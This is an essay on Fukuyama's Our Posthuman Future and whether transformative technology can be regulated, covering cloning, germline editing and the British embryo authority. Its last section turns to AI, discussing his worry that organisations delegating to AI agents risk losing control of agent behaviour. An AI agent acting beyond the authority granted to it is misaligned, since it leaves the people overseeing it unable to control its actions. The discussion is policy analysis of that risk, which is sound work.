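# Fukuyama's Our Posthuman Future as a model for regulating transformative technology

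## The book and its argument that technology can be controlled

*Our Posthuman Future* is a 2002 book by the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama about what biotechnology may do to politics. Fukuyama was known for *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), in which he argued that liberal democracy had outlasted every serious rival. Some critics answered that history could hardly end while science kept advancing. He came to think they were right, and in the 2002 book he tries to work out what follows. When it was published, he taught at Johns Hopkins University and sat on President George W. Bush's bioethics council. He is now at Stanford.

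Fukuyama describes four developments, starting with the nearest. Scientists are learning how genes and the brain shape behaviour. Drug companies are learning to change mood and attention, with Prozac and Ritalin as his early examples. Medicine is lengthening life, which he considers good for each person but bad for a society whose older generations no longer give up their positions to younger ones. The last is genetic engineering. He most fears germline engineering, which changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change.

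Fukuyama's fear is political. In a June 2001 lecture reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2001), he said that human rights have to rest on "some kind of concept of human nature". In his view, people differ in talent and culture but are in fact alike enough to deal with one another as equals, and the American Declaration of Independence depends on that likeness. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote near the end of his life that most people are not born with saddles on their backs, nor a few born booted and spurred to ride them. That might no longer be true if parents could buy genetic advantages for their children, and so for all their later descendants.

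Fukuyama uses "Factor X" to mean the essence that all people share, regardless of race, wealth, talent and other accidental traits. According to the podcaster Joseph Walker's *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future'*, it is a whole made up of reason, language, moral choice, emotion, consciousness and other qualities, none of which is enough alone.

Prospect's reviewer rejected Fukuyama's argument that equal rights rest on a shared human nature. The reviewer wrote that equal dignity and rights "are not, and never have been, empirical facts", but are valuable fictions that people can hold to while knowing how unequal human endowments are. If the reviewer is right, germline engineering is less of a threat than Fukuyama supposed. But a government might want to restrict it for other reasons, such as safety, and would still need to know whether restriction can work.

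### The reply to the inevitability thesis

Fukuyama proposes that the state regulate human biotechnology through a new agency that would allow some uses and forbid others. He expected many people to dismiss this before looking at the details, because they believe that politics cannot stop or steer technological advance and that attempts to regulate it must therefore fail. This view can be called the inevitability thesis. In *Gene Regime* (2002), a *Foreign Policy* essay based on the book, he noted that enthusiasts and investors assert the thesis gleefully, while people who would like to slow the technology down assert it in despair.

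Fukuyama acknowledges that researchers can move abroad if one country forbids a line of research, but he denies that this makes regulation futile. He reports that most German drug and biotech companies had already moved their laboratories to Britain, the United States and other less restrictive places. Britain had legalised cloning for research in 2001, and Singapore and Israel were interested in the stem-cell work that American policy discouraged.

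Fukuyama argues from the technologies that governments already restrict. Nobody may freely develop or trade nuclear technology, whether for bombs or for power stations, and the same goes for long-range missiles, chemical and germ weapons, human organs for transplant, and drugs that act on the brain. He even includes the internet, since the Chinese authorities had made Yahoo and Microsoft restrict unsympathetic stories by threatening their right to operate in China. Censorship is an odd example to use in favor of control, but it does show how much leverage a state with a large market has. He concludes only that governments can control the "speed and scope" of technological development, not that they can stop it. At the Carnegie Council in May 2002, he added that nobody can or should halt the growth of scientific knowledge, but that politics can steer its application in products and procedures.

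Fukuyama argues that a rule can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every breach. This is his answer to sceptics who object that control is incomplete for every item on the list. Every country punishes murder, and nobody thinks the law should be repealed because people still commit it. An American ban on cloning would therefore still be worth having even if some Americans travelled abroad to clone themselves.

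The comparison with murder answers the demand for a leakproof regime, since no law prevents every violation. It works best, though, when the harm from each breach does not spread. Unlike a murder, a laboratory's publication of a working method may make the next breach easier for everybody, and an engineered virus or an inherited gene can keep spreading after the police intervene. For technologies like these, regulation depends on how many breaches a society can absorb, which the comparison does not help to estimate.

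Fukuyama also thinks it is harmful to believe that technology's spread is inevitable. He writes that this belief is false but "could become a self-fulfilling prophecy if adopted by too many people". Legislators who are sure that rules will fail won't take the trouble to write and enforce them. The technology will then spread unchecked, which will seem to confirm the belief. This reasoning was part of his case for an outright ban on reproductive cloning, the making of a child who is a genetic copy of an existing person. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Posthuman Future?*, which summarised an article he published that winter, he thought such a ban would also show that political control of biotechnology is achievable.

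Fukuyama argued that national rules have to come before international ones. Governments can harmonise their rules only once they have some, and he thought large countries with a stake in biotechnology would not accept a ready-made treaty from the United Nations before they had decided on their own policies. He expected other countries to watch American law closely, as they had with food safety and medicines.

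Fukuyama says that a national cloning ban can hold up even if other countries are permissive, then concedes that regulation "cannot work in a globalized world unless it is global in scope". These claims are in tension, but both can be true for different aims. A country can keep its own clinics out of cloning, but it cannot achieve the book's underlying aim of preserving human nature on its own.

Fukuyama also did not trust the biotechnology industry to police itself. He thought self-regulation suits fields that do little harm to society, where the issues are technical and firms have their own reasons to behave, such as technical standards and bank settlements. Biotechnology no longer met those conditions. The American industry spent nearly $11 billion on research in 2000, employed more than 150,000 people and had doubled in size since 1993, and Fukuyama saw "too many commercial interests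 chasing too much money". He did credit research scientists with having done an admirable job of policing themselves until then, including in human experimentation. That praise is hard to reconcile with the history of human experimentation he tells in the same essay.

### Human experimentation as a precedent

In its early years the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, had scientists review one another's proposals and mostly let them decide what risks their subjects should run. Three scandals discredited this arrangement. In 1963 it came out that doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital had injected feeble patients with live cancer cells. The second scandal, in the mid-1960s, was at Willowbrook, where researchers had infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. In 1972 the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers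 had observed 399 poor black men with syphilis for 40 years. The researchers didn't tell the men what they had, and left many of them untreated even after medicines existed.

New federal regulations followed in 1974, along with a national commission on the protection of research subjects. They laid the groundwork for today's institutional review boards, the committees that must examine federally funded research on people. Scientists had resisted, arguing that the medical benefits outweighed the possible harms and that only their own community could judge the matter. The rules were adopted over their objections in the United States, which Fukuyama describes as supposedly the country most hostile to government regulation.

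Of the precedents on the list, only the rules on human experimentation help show whether a democracy will hold back a treatment that patients want. They slow medicine down every day, for ethical reasons, and doctors and patients have put up with them for half a century. Controls on nuclear and chemical technology are weaker evidence because, as the theologian Marc Guerra pointed out in a review for First Things, people object to them far less than to controls on cures. It is easy to explain why nobody should make chemical weapons, and much harder to explain why parents should not raise a child's low IQ. Fukuyama half agrees, since he writes that obvious threats are the easiest to deal with.

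The case also has limits, some of which Fukuyama reports himself. He describes the review boards as covering federally funded research, but much of biotechnology is privately funded. In 2001 a federal advisory commission was still asking for a single, stronger oversight office, and the government briefly suspended clinical trials at Johns Hopkins after a research subject died. International rules had an even more uneven record. The Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials of Nazi doctors, required consent but changed little in practice elsewhere. Doctors preferred the Helsinki Declaration of 1964, largely because their own world association had written it.

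Timing may be the bigger difficulty. Controls followed the harm, at Tuskegee by 40 years. To a libertarian, this is roughly the right order. A critic replying to Fukuyama in Reason's *Clones, Gays, and the Elderly* opposed any law against such technologies until problems appeared. Fukuyama had cited South Korea's success in dealing with its sex-ratio imbalance in favour of regulation, but the critic took it as evidence that societies can safely wait. That seems fair for sex selection, where a country can notice the trend and correct it, but much less so for a genetic change that the first patients will pass on to their children.

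### The scale of 2002

Fukuyama wanted this sort of control only for some technologies. He had welcomed the deregulation of the Reagan and Thatcher years, and he ranked technologies by how much regulation their dangers call for. Nuclear technology was at the top. Everybody understood after the first explosion what it could do, so governments controlled it tightly from the start. He put information technology at the bottom because in 2002 he thought it brought many benefits and few harms. It could help people launder money or distribute pornography, but governments could deal with much of this without heavy regulation.

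Biotechnology falls between them because its benefits and harms come together. Some of its dangers, such as a new virus, would be as obvious as those of a bomb. Fukuyama worried more about products that buyers might welcome despite their harms, such as a drug that relieves depression but also reduces creativity somewhat, and he doubted that any cost-benefit analysis would catch those harms.

The information-technology end of the scale has aged worst. In the book, Fukuyama treats the networked personal computer as a welcome refutation of George Orwell's *1984*, because it let citizens watch the government. In *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, a 2025 interview with Walker, he called the internet "a much more disruptive force than I imagined at the time" and blamed it for destroying the common stock of facts that democracy needs. He had judged the technology years before social media.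 Anyone who uses the scale has to treat a technology's place on it as provisional, which is a problem for regulators because rules are easiest to write early.

### Control or only delay

The record since 2002 supports Fukuyama's argument more than we would expect if technology could not be controlled, though it doesn't settle how much credit regulation deserves.

Nuclear weapons have the longest history of any item on his list. A 1963 Pentagon memo predicted eight new nuclear powers, for a total of twelve (Knox and Squassoni, 2021). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Only North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006, has joined since the book came out. South Africa had built half a dozen weapons and dismantled them before then. According to Knox and Squassoni,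 most observers give the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 the main credit for limiting the spread. Some of the credit must go to other causes, because the Pentagon memo listed cost and lack of military need among the things that might hold states back, and those would have worked without any treaty.

On recent evidence, governments have limited the number of nuclear states quite well but have done rather badly at limiting those states' arsenals. Kristensen and Korda estimate that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. In June 2026 their institute in Stockholm, SIPRI, warned that states were relying more on nuclear weapons and so reversing decades of efforts to reduce them.

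Reproductive cloning is a somewhat weaker example of successful control than it first appears. Fukuyama counted 24 countries that had banned it by November 2001. Rumours of cloned pregnancies in the spring of 2002 were never confirmed, and nobody has since shown that a cloned child exists. But his count included the United Kingdom, where a court had just ruled that the 1990 statute did not cover cloning, and Parliament had to pass another. Germany and France asked the United Nations in 2001 for a worldwide ban, but states could not agree on whether to forbid cloning for research as well, and the UN adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. The low odds of success also help explain the absence of clones. Prospect's reviewer noted in 2002 that a cloned embryo had only a slim chance of becoming a living child, and few people want to break a law for such a small chance.

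Germline engineering is the harder test because someone did break the rules. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had altered with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A third child followed in 2019, and Walker knows of no others. The Chinese authorities stopped the work. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and since 2021 China's criminal code has covered implanting edited or cloned embryos. Fukuyama had written in 2002 that if any region opted out of an international consensus, it would be Asia. The first breach did come there, but so far the Chinese government has acted against such work, contrary to what he expected.

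Elsewhere the rules are mostly national and prohibitive. In a survey published in 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it. No worldwide treaty backs these laws. Walker calls the result a de facto global moratorium on such births, which seems about right.

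In a quarter of a century, three gene-edited children have been born, and their creation led to a prison sentence. This fits the comparison with murder, since the rule was broken, the breach was punished and the rule is still in force. The test has been shorter than it looks, however, because CRISPR dates only from 2012, and before that hardly anyone could have edited an embryo precisely enough to be worth stopping. Some of the present restraint also comes from doctors' fear of harming a child, which will weaken as the technique improves. Fukuyama himself doesn't expect the barrier to last. He told Walker that the obstacles were "still fairly high" but that he thought it would happen because the path was so obvious for somebody with money and ambition.

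That sounds like a prediction of delay. Delay still meets the standard Fukuyama set in 2002, because he claimed only that the speed and scope of technological development can be controlled. Its value depends on what a society does with the time. If the society only waits, the technology will still arrive, as those who thought it inevitable predicted, but later than they expected.

### His later doubts about monitoring

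Fukuyama's own confidence had slipped by 2023, as shown by his conversation with Mathilde Fasting of the Norwegian think tank Civita, which the magazine American Purpose published on 1 August 2023 as *Democracy and the AI Revolution*. They probably spoke that June, when Fukuyama addressed the Oslo Freedom Forum. The University of Oslo announced a public breakfast conversation between them on AI and biotechnology, organised with the forum.

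He told Fasting that the world can monitor nuclear programmes because making the fuel requires industrial plants that satellites can photograph and inspectors can visit. "With biotech," he said, "it's impossible." A CRISPR gene-editing laboratory now fits inside a shipping container, and high-school students compete in using the technique. He described a Stanford colleague who writes norms for the student teams because nobody could monitor them, and another who worried about a researcher who had reportedly built a new variant of monkeypox from a genetic sequence on the internet. Fukuyama concluded that the only hope of regulating such work is for researchers to impose standards on themselves.

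In 2002 Fukuyama had said that self-regulation was no longer enough, but by 2023 it was all he could offer, at least for this kind of work. He had also changed how he ranked technologies. He used to rank them by how plainly dangerous they are, which put biotechnology in the middle. In 2023 he was in effect ranking them by how easily an outsider can see what people are doing, which makes biotechnology the hardest case and nuclear weapons the easy one. If so, the control of nuclear weapons, the most impressive example on his old list, owed a lot to the size of the equipment.

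The reversal can be overstated. Fukuyama's examples in 2023 were mostly about microbes and small laboratories, where one person may do the damage unseen. He had also seen that danger in 2002. Writing a few months after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, he said that the threat of a rogue researcher "needs somehow to be addressed", but he did not pursue the point. Germline engineering of people differs in practice because it requires eggs, a fertility clinic, a doctor willing to transfer the embryo, and a woman willing to carry it for nine months, and it produces a child. These requirements don't guarantee early detection, since He Jiankui kept his work secret until he announced it. But a government that licenses clinics knows whom to inspect, which it would not with a laboratory in a shipping container.

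## The agency Fukuyama proposed and how it would sort uses

In 2002 no federal agency decided what American fertility clinics could do with embryos. Fukuyama proposed creating one in the last chapter of *Our Posthuman Future*. Governments had mostly relied on advisory commissions of scientists, theologians, historians and bioethicists, but he thought the time for these was ending. He considered many bioethicists "sophisticated (and sophistic) justifiers" of whatever scientists wanted to do. He called this regulatory capture, which means that a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees.

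Fukuyama wanted an agency that could enforce its decisions and judge the ethics of a procedure as well as its safety. It would employ people from outside medicine and science, and it would have authority over all research and development, whoever paid for it. Until the early 1990s, nearly all American biomedical research ran on federal money, so the NIH could control it through its own rules. By 2002, researchers could avoid those rules by using private money. When the government refused to fund research that harmed embryos, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin used other funds to grow the first human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body.

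Fukuyama wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but he thought a ban was a poor model for most other coming technologies. He preferred to draw lines "not around the procedure itself but within its range of possible uses". This is permitted-use regulation, which sorts the uses of one technology into allowed, allowed under conditions, and forbidden. He saw little point in arguing in advance about exactly where the lines should go. Regulators would find out by trial and error, as they do when they cut the legal limit for a toxin in drinking water from fifty parts per million to five.

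In *Toward a More Communitarian Future?*, the law professor June Carbone wrote that Fukuyama makes a compelling case for concern but is less persuasive about a liberal-democratic framework for governing what he fears. The criticism seems fair, since he says little about who would run the agency or how citizens could influence it.

He worked on those questions for the next four years with Franco Furger, a Swiss technology consultant. Their 471-page *Beyond Bioethics* (Fukuyama and Furger, 2006) sets out the full design. They had presented a draft to Bush's bioethics council on 2 December 2004, after 18 months of work and about eleven meetings with a study group of 39 people from industry, medicine and research. The transcript of the President's Council on Bioethics' *Session 4* (2004) contains the plan and the objections of Fukuyama's fellow members.

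### Principles, bans and licences

Fukuyama and Furger began with a ranked list of principles, an idea they took from a new Canadian law. In 2004 the order was:

1. the health and well-being of the children
2. access to fertility treatment for infertile couples
3. the health and well-being of the women who undergo it
4. free and informed consent
5. a preference for therapy over enhancement, that is, for treating disease over improving healthy people

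The final report moved therapy above consent and added limits on the trade in eggs, sperm and embryos, according to Reason's *Medievalizing Biotech Regulation*.

Children come before would-be parents because, in Fukuyama's view, a couple's wish for a child can occasionally outweigh the child's interests. Women come third because they accept the risks of treatment voluntarily. Fukuyama bases one of the bans on his view that a child's well-being includes a biological tie to a mother and a father, though not everyone would agree with that view.

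The short list of bans covered cloning a child, bringing a human-animal hybrid to birth, patenting a human embryo, and creating a child without the usual tie to two parents, for instance by fusing two embryos so that the child has four parents. Fukuyama also included germline engineering because, he told the Council, he saw no safe way to do it "now or in the foreseeable future".

That reason is much narrower than the one in the book, where he feared that germline engineering would destroy human equality. A ban that rests on safety loses its basis once the technique is safe. In a 2002 exchange in Reason with the biotechnology advocate Gregory Stock, he had already conceded that if a technology proved safe, cheap, effective and highly desirable, government could not stop it and probably should not try.

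The agency would permit a second group of activities under its supervision: embryo screening (genetic testing of IVF embryos before a doctor places one in the womb), sex selection, the sale of eggs and sperm, and research on early embryos, including cloned ones. To allow embryo research, Fukuyama had to take a position on the embryo, and he gave it an "intermediate moral status", like that of a corpse, which medical students may dissect but nobody may casually throw away.

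Enhancement was not on the list of bans. In the book, Fukuyama had written that regulators should allow medicine to cure cystic fibrosis but not to make children cleverer or taller. In 2004 he told the Council that he did not think a ban on enhancement was necessary or desirable. The agency could instead favour therapy by making enhancement more expensive to get approved and demanding stronger proof that it was safe.

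### Three requests to screen an embryo

Embryo screening shows how the agency would sort uses, because the same laboratory procedure serves very different purposes. Fukuyama did not publish rulings on particular cases, so the examples below apply his principles to three imaginary couples.

Suppose both partners in a couple carry a gene for a disease that kills in early childhood, and they want to test their embryos and use one without the disease. The agency would allow the test because it would class it as therapy rather than enhancement, but it would still check that the test was accurate, that the couple understood it, and that the clinic accounted for the remaining embryos. The procedure heals nobody, since the doctor picks one embryo and leaves another. Fukuyama still counts it as therapy, but someone who gives every embryo the status of a child could not agree.

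Another couple wants a boy. The line between therapy and enhancement does not help here, because a boy is neither healthier nor better than a girl. The exception is a couple who choose a girl to avoid a disease that mainly affects boys, which puts them in the same position as the first couple. Fukuyama objects to sex selection because of its effect on society. He told the Carnegie Council in 2002 that 122 boys were born for every 100 girls in South Korea in the early 1990s, and 117 in China. Each family's choice was rational given a preference for sons, but the combined effect was disastrous. Yet none of his ranked principles covers harm to society at large, so the agency would need a reason from outside its own list to refuse the couple. It might not find one in a country where parents want girls about as often as boys.

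The third couple has several healthy embryos and wants the one with the best genetic prospects for intelligence. This is enhancement, so the couple would face the higher barrier, but it is hard to say what that barrier would be. Fukuyama's main safety argument is that a side effect of genetic enhancement may not appear until the child is sixty and the parents are dead. That is a good argument against adding a gene but a much weaker one against screening, because the chosen embryo has only its parents' genes and could have been conceived without any test. The agency could ask whether the prediction was accurate, but its only other reason to discourage the couple would be that it preferred therapy to enhancement.

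The line between therapy and enhancement is also unclear in intermediate cases. Most people would call avoiding a severe intellectual disability therapy, but the label is less clear for an embryo whose predicted intelligence is slightly below average. Critics raise the same problem about height. If doctors may give growth hormone to a child in the shortest 0.5 per cent, why not to a child in the fifth percentile, or the fiftieth?

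Fukuyama answers with the example of Ritalin. Some children are so hyperactive that they cannot function without it, while others would take it only for a high. Doctors disagree about a large group in between. The American drug authorities nonetheless require a prescription and act against recreational use, and he thinks this works better than banning the drug or selling it over the counter. The example shows that a regulator can enforce a distinction even when its boundary is vague. But it is less reassuring about the children in the middle, since family doctors decide those cases and Fukuyama believes they prescribe too much.

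### Why he wanted a new body

Fukuyama and Furger compared four ways to regulate biotechnology. The cheapest was to extend the powers of existing agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs, medical devices and biologics (products made from living material), but it may judge them only on safety and effectiveness. It had claimed authority over cloning by treating a human embryo as a biologic, but several lawyers told Fukuyama that this argument would fail in court. The NIH can weigh ethics, but only in research that the government funds.

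Congress could instead legislate directly on each technology. Fukuyama wanted it to settle the largest questions, above all the status of the embryo, because he thought no regulator should decide something so divisive. He considered legislation excessive for everything else. For example, he did not believe Congress had the time or the inclination to pass a law on whether parents should be free to select an embryo so that the child can give bone marrow to a sick sibling.

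Two professional associations already set standards for American fertility clinics, but nobody had enough information to judge how well this self-regulation worked. Fukuyama added that self-regulation works best when an industry fears that formal rules will follow if it fails.

The remaining option was a new authority. To explain why an existing agency would not do, Fukuyama told the President's Council on Bioethics about the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railways. Congress later gave it trucking too, since trucks carried goods across state lines. Fukuyama said most experts in administrative law came to regard this as a serious mistake, because the economics and politics of trucking were different and the commission's expertise did not transfer. When civil aviation arrived, Congress set up separate regulators for it. He expected the FDA to have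 the same trouble with ethics that the commission had with trucking, since its staff had never seen moral judgement as part of their work.

The comparison supports a separate agency, though not the kind Fukuyama had in mind. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, who also sat on the Council and favoured federal regulation, pointed out that American regulators run by a board of commissioners had mostly failed, because presidents fill the seats with people from the industry. His examples included the railway commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, one of the separate bodies Fukuyama had just praised. Wilson thought agencies with a single head had done better, since everyone knows whom to blame. Fukuyama replied that he was not set on a commission and had started with one only because the British had one, but the final report still called for commissioners.

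### The British model

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which Parliament created in 1990, inspects and licenses centres that offer fertility treatment or do embryo research. Fukuyama told the Council that the HFEA registers and tracks every embryo British clinics produce. It also decides which uses to allow. When *Beyond Bioethics* came out, couples needed its permission to screen embryos for an inherited disease, and it had refused to let couples choose a child's sex.

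Fukuyama (2005), in *Human biomedicine and the problem of governance*, explained that he had earlier supported a broad ban on cloning partly because a narrow one would be hard to enforce. Once laboratories may clone embryos for research, someone could place one in a womb. With tracking, a public authority would know where every embryo is, so the state could allow the research and still prevent a birth. Permitted-use regulation depends on this kind of record, because a regulator that cannot see how people use a technology can only allow or forbid all uses.

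Britain was also one of the leading countries in stem-cell research, which Fukuyama took as evidence that strict rules and strong science can coexist. He also argued that rules help science, because the public will accept controversial research more readily if it trusts someone to prevent abuses. Ronald Bailey, *Reason*'s science correspondent, said this was plainly wrong. *Reason* cited a *Guardian* report in which the stem-cell researcher Alison Murdoch complained that regulation had made her field look as if it had "barbed wire around it".

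British researchers were divided, however. When a later government planned to abolish the HFEA, scientists joined politicians in protest, according to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. The authority survived, and in June 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics still described the 1990 Act as a success, while warning that science was outgrowing it. The British record supports the view that regulation and research can coexist, but it is weaker evidence that regulation produced the research, since American limits on federal funding may also have helped Britain take the lead.

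The HFEA's main purpose also differed from the one Fukuyama needed. The Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose?* points out that the status of the embryo dominated the debates that led to the 1990 Act. Fukuyama wanted a regulator of this type to protect human nature from enhancement, and the British experience gives less guidance on how to do that.

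### Who should decide

In the book, Fukuyama expected regulators to reach acceptable compromises as interested parties pushed against each other. By 2004 he had lost faith in that process, arguing that the organised groups, from scientists to opponents of abortion, were far more polarised than the public. The public held a combination of views that neither camp shared. He cited a Harris poll in which 72 per cent of Americans supported stem-cell research on embryos left over from IVF and 13 per cent opposed it. But the public opposed research cloning by two to one when pollsters mentioned both the benefits and the destruction of embryos.

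American agencies already invite comments on draft rules, but Fukuyama thought this changed little because the agencies have usually settled the matter with the main interest groups beforehand. He preferred the consensus conference, a method common in Denmark, in which a small group of citizens learns about a technology and then tries to agree on how to regulate it. Because one panel of twenty people can hardly represent a country, he proposed a couple of dozen or more, balanced by region, age, sex and occupation. Other citizens would deliberate online. Commissioners appointed by the president would consider all this before deciding.

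Leon Kass, the Council's chairman, worried that such an agency would merely follow public opinion and "blow with the wind". Fukuyama answered that the commissioners would combine public opinion with their own judgement. A 2007 letter to the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, pointed out that this leaves open what should happen when the two conflict. In the same issue, Susannah Baruch of Johns Hopkins doubted that there was a settled public view to consult, since her centre's surveys had found opinion on stem cells highly changeable.

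Another Council member, the philosopher Alfonso Gómez-Lobo, asked why a society should hand decisions about human life to a board of 17, the size of the British one, when it has a legislature and courts. Fukuyama replied that America had already left those decisions to the market, and that no law prevented a clinic from producing a child with four biological parents.

Bailey preferred to leave these choices to the market, or at least to parents. He argued that the agency would let strangers vote on what kind of children people may have, and he pointed to how American governments had used such power. In 1873 Congress outlawed sending contraceptives by mail, and by the 1960s state officials had sterilised some 66,000 people whom they considered unfit. This history is a strong reason to limit any such agency's powers, but it doesn't show that parents alone should decide. Bailey himself would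 ban attempts to create a child who is half chimpanzee. Fukuyama replied to libertarians in general that even loving, uncoerced parents can make choices that harm society or a child who had no say.

Bailey also listed Supreme Court rulings against state interference in reproduction, including Roe v. Wade (1973). Fukuyama had told the Council that he expected no constitutional obstacle, because he thought judges would read any right to procreate narrowly. The Court overturned Roe in 2022, which makes his forecast look more plausible than it did at the time.

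### What became of the proposal

Congress never created the agency. Fukuyama had foreseen resistance from industry, scientists and patients' groups, and he tried to persuade companies that regulation would benefit them. His example was Monsanto, which in the early 1990s considered asking for stricter rules on its genetically modified crops, including labels, but new managers dropped the idea. Europe then required labels, and American farmers lost export markets.

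Disputes over embryos proved a bigger obstacle to the agency than the industry did. In 2007 the *Hastings Center Report* published an essay by Furger and Fukuyama with four replies, listed in The Hastings Center's *Regulating Reprogenetics*. James Fossett argued for decentralised governance, and John Robertson defended "muddling through". In the letters that followed, Caplan (2007) judged that the chance for a federal agency had passed, and recommended model laws that states could adopt one at a time. Baruch did not object to the agency in principle but thought Congress would never agree on it. She pointed to a popular bill against genetic discrimination, which had stalled in the Senate partly because a few lawmakers worried about whether it protected embryos. Congress passed that bill the following year, but it gave nobody power over embryos.

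Fukuyama suggested in 2005 that Americans might act only after a scandal on the scale of Willowbrook. The birth of gene-edited twins in China in 2018 was a plausible candidate, but the Washington Examiner's *Oversight Needed* found no sign afterwards that Congress meant to update the regulatory system. Congress already had a blunter restriction in place, having used its annual spending laws since late 2015 to stop the FDA from considering trials of heritable embryo editing.

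Canada did build such an agency. Its Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004 ended 15 years of policy work and, according to Impact Ethics, created a national body to enforce a set of bans and license a separate group of "controlled activities". This was close to Fukuyama's scheme, except that Canada banned research cloning. Quebec challenged the licensing provisions on the ground that health care is a provincial responsibility. In December 2010 the Supreme Court struck down most of the licensing powers in a 4-4-1 decision, according to WeirFoulds' *Case Law Update* (2011). The bans, which Quebec had not challenged, stayed in force.

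The government announced in its 2012 budget that it would close the agency and transfer its remaining work to the health ministry. The court ruling was part of the reason, but Downie and Baylis, in *The Tale of Assisted Human Reproduction Canada*, also blame a series of squandered opportunities to regulate in the interests of patients and their children. Fukuyama had considered whether an agency might violate parents' rights, but the Canadian agency lost its powers in a dispute over which level of government should hold them. An American version might have faced a similar challenge, because the states have traditionally regulated medical practice.

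## How Fukuyama and others carry the argument over to AI

In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama discusses AI only briefly, in a passage on consciousness, and offers no plan for regulating it. He is answering researchers who assumed that the brain is a very complex organic computer. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two of the writers he names, predicted on this basis that complex enough machines would become conscious. Fukuyama accepts that conscious machines would matter greatly for human dignity, because they would prove that people are only complicated machines, but he considers them a remote possibility. He suspects that machines will come very close to human intelligence but finds it "impossible to see how they will come to acquire human emotions" (quoted in Walker's notes on the book).

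Fukuyama regards emotions as the source of human purposes and values, and as at least as important to human dignity as reason. A machine that reasoned perfectly but felt nothing would therefore lack Factor X, the shared essence on which he bases equal rights. He also dismisses the Turing test, which measures whether a machine's conversation can pass for a person's. In his view, outward behaviour does not reveal whether the machine experiences anything.

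Fukuyama's guess about intelligence has held up well, considering that human-level AI sounded like science fiction in 2002. Whether a machine can feel is still unknown. But the passage is only about whether a machine could count as a person. Fukuyama did not ask what an unfeeling machine might do if people put it in charge of something, which became his main concern about AI more than twenty years later.

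### Rivals who might pull ahead

When Fukuyama spoke to Mathilde Fasting in 2023, he mostly feared that AI would make democracy's existing problems worse. Fake images would lead people to distrust all digital evidence, including photographs shown in court. Targeted advertising would become harder to detect, because software could change its approach once people noticed it. He didn't want to ban the technology, and hoped that AI tools could certify where a picture or document came from.

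He was less hopeful about regulating AI as a whole. He described the history of technology as a race between invention and society's ability to regulate it, and said that Europe had 150 years of religious warfare before it came to terms with the printing press. He said countries also compete with one another over AI, so if Europe or the United States limited its own development, China might pull ahead and use the technology against them. "Unless we have a global regulatory scheme," he told Fasting, "we're stuck in this competition."

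This is close to the inevitability thesis he rejected in 2002, but AI differs from cloning. A country that bans cloning keeps most of the benefit even if Singapore allows it, while one that restricts AI might end up weaker than if it had done nothing. His old answer to sceptics, the comparison with murder, does not help here because no country falls behind its rivals by punishing murderers.

Fukuyama concluded that control had to be global, not that it was impossible. That creates a problem for his earlier advice to start with national rules, because a government that fears falling behind may never write them.

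### The problem of delegation

When Walker interviewed him in 2025, Fukuyama was reluctant to make predictions, and compared the task to asking Thomas Edison to foresee every use of electricity. Still, he called general-purpose AI "really, really big" and expected institutions to lag further behind it than they had behind earlier inventions. McAuley, in *Public ideas*, described him as dampening far-out ideas about AI and as believing that biotechnology may matter more in the long run. Fukuyama did call the challenge from biotechnology more fundamental, but he was comparing it with the internet. When Walker asked whether biotechnology or AI was more likely to bring about a posthuman future, Fukuyama said it was hard to know and might be both.

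Walker drew on the book to ask whether an AI could ever have Factor X. He then asked whether the answer would matter in politics if millions of people came to believe AIs were conscious, as the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had believed of one of his company's models. Fukuyama answered "maybe" and turned to power, which he considered the bigger issue. Computers already process information for people, but he suspected that people would eventually let them make life-and-death decisions too.

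Fukuyama had been thinking about delegation since the late 1990s, when he and a colleague at the RAND Corporation studied whether the US Army could learn from Silicon Valley's flat organisations. In June 2025 he applied the idea to AI in *Delegation and Destruction*, an essay excerpted by RealClearBooks. He wrote that learning more about AI's future had made him better appreciate its dangers, some of which came from people misusing it in ways such as making fake videos, raiding bank accounts or attacking infrastructure. His argument about delegation concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions.

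The argument starts with human organisations. They need a hierarchy because coordinating everyone through separate agreements is costly, a point Fukuyama took from the economist Ronald Coase in a talk described in Stanford CDDRL's *Rethinking Bureaucracy*. But the people at the top know too little about local conditions. A lieutenant attacking a village knows more about what is happening there than a general 100 kilometres away. At Toyota, any assembly-line worker who saw a defect could pull a cord and stop the whole line. Fukuyama connects these cases to Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay on knowledge, which he summarises as the claim that 99 per cent of the useful information in an economy is local. Good organisations therefore delegate authority, and he told Walker that most dysfunctional ones delegate too little.

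Fukuyama also wrote that organisations which delegate "risk losing control of agent behavior", in a passage that a reader quoted on Persuasion, the online magazine that carries his column. They have to balance the agent's freedom against their own control because they cannot maximise both. In a 2013 article he had argued that the right balance depends on the abilities of the people who receive the authority. For example, the Federal Reserve can leave much to its staff economists, while airport security screeners need simple rules.

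If organisations apply the same rule to AI agents, they will give the agents more authority as the agents become more capable. An agent that has to ask permission at every step also saves its user little time. Competition may add to the pressure to delegate. One of Fukuyama's readers argued that no president could gather a cabinet quickly enough to respond to hypersonic missiles, so governments would programme AI to respond on its own. Fukuyama expects people to go too far, and the summary of his podcast, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, begins "We are going to delegate too much authority to machines".

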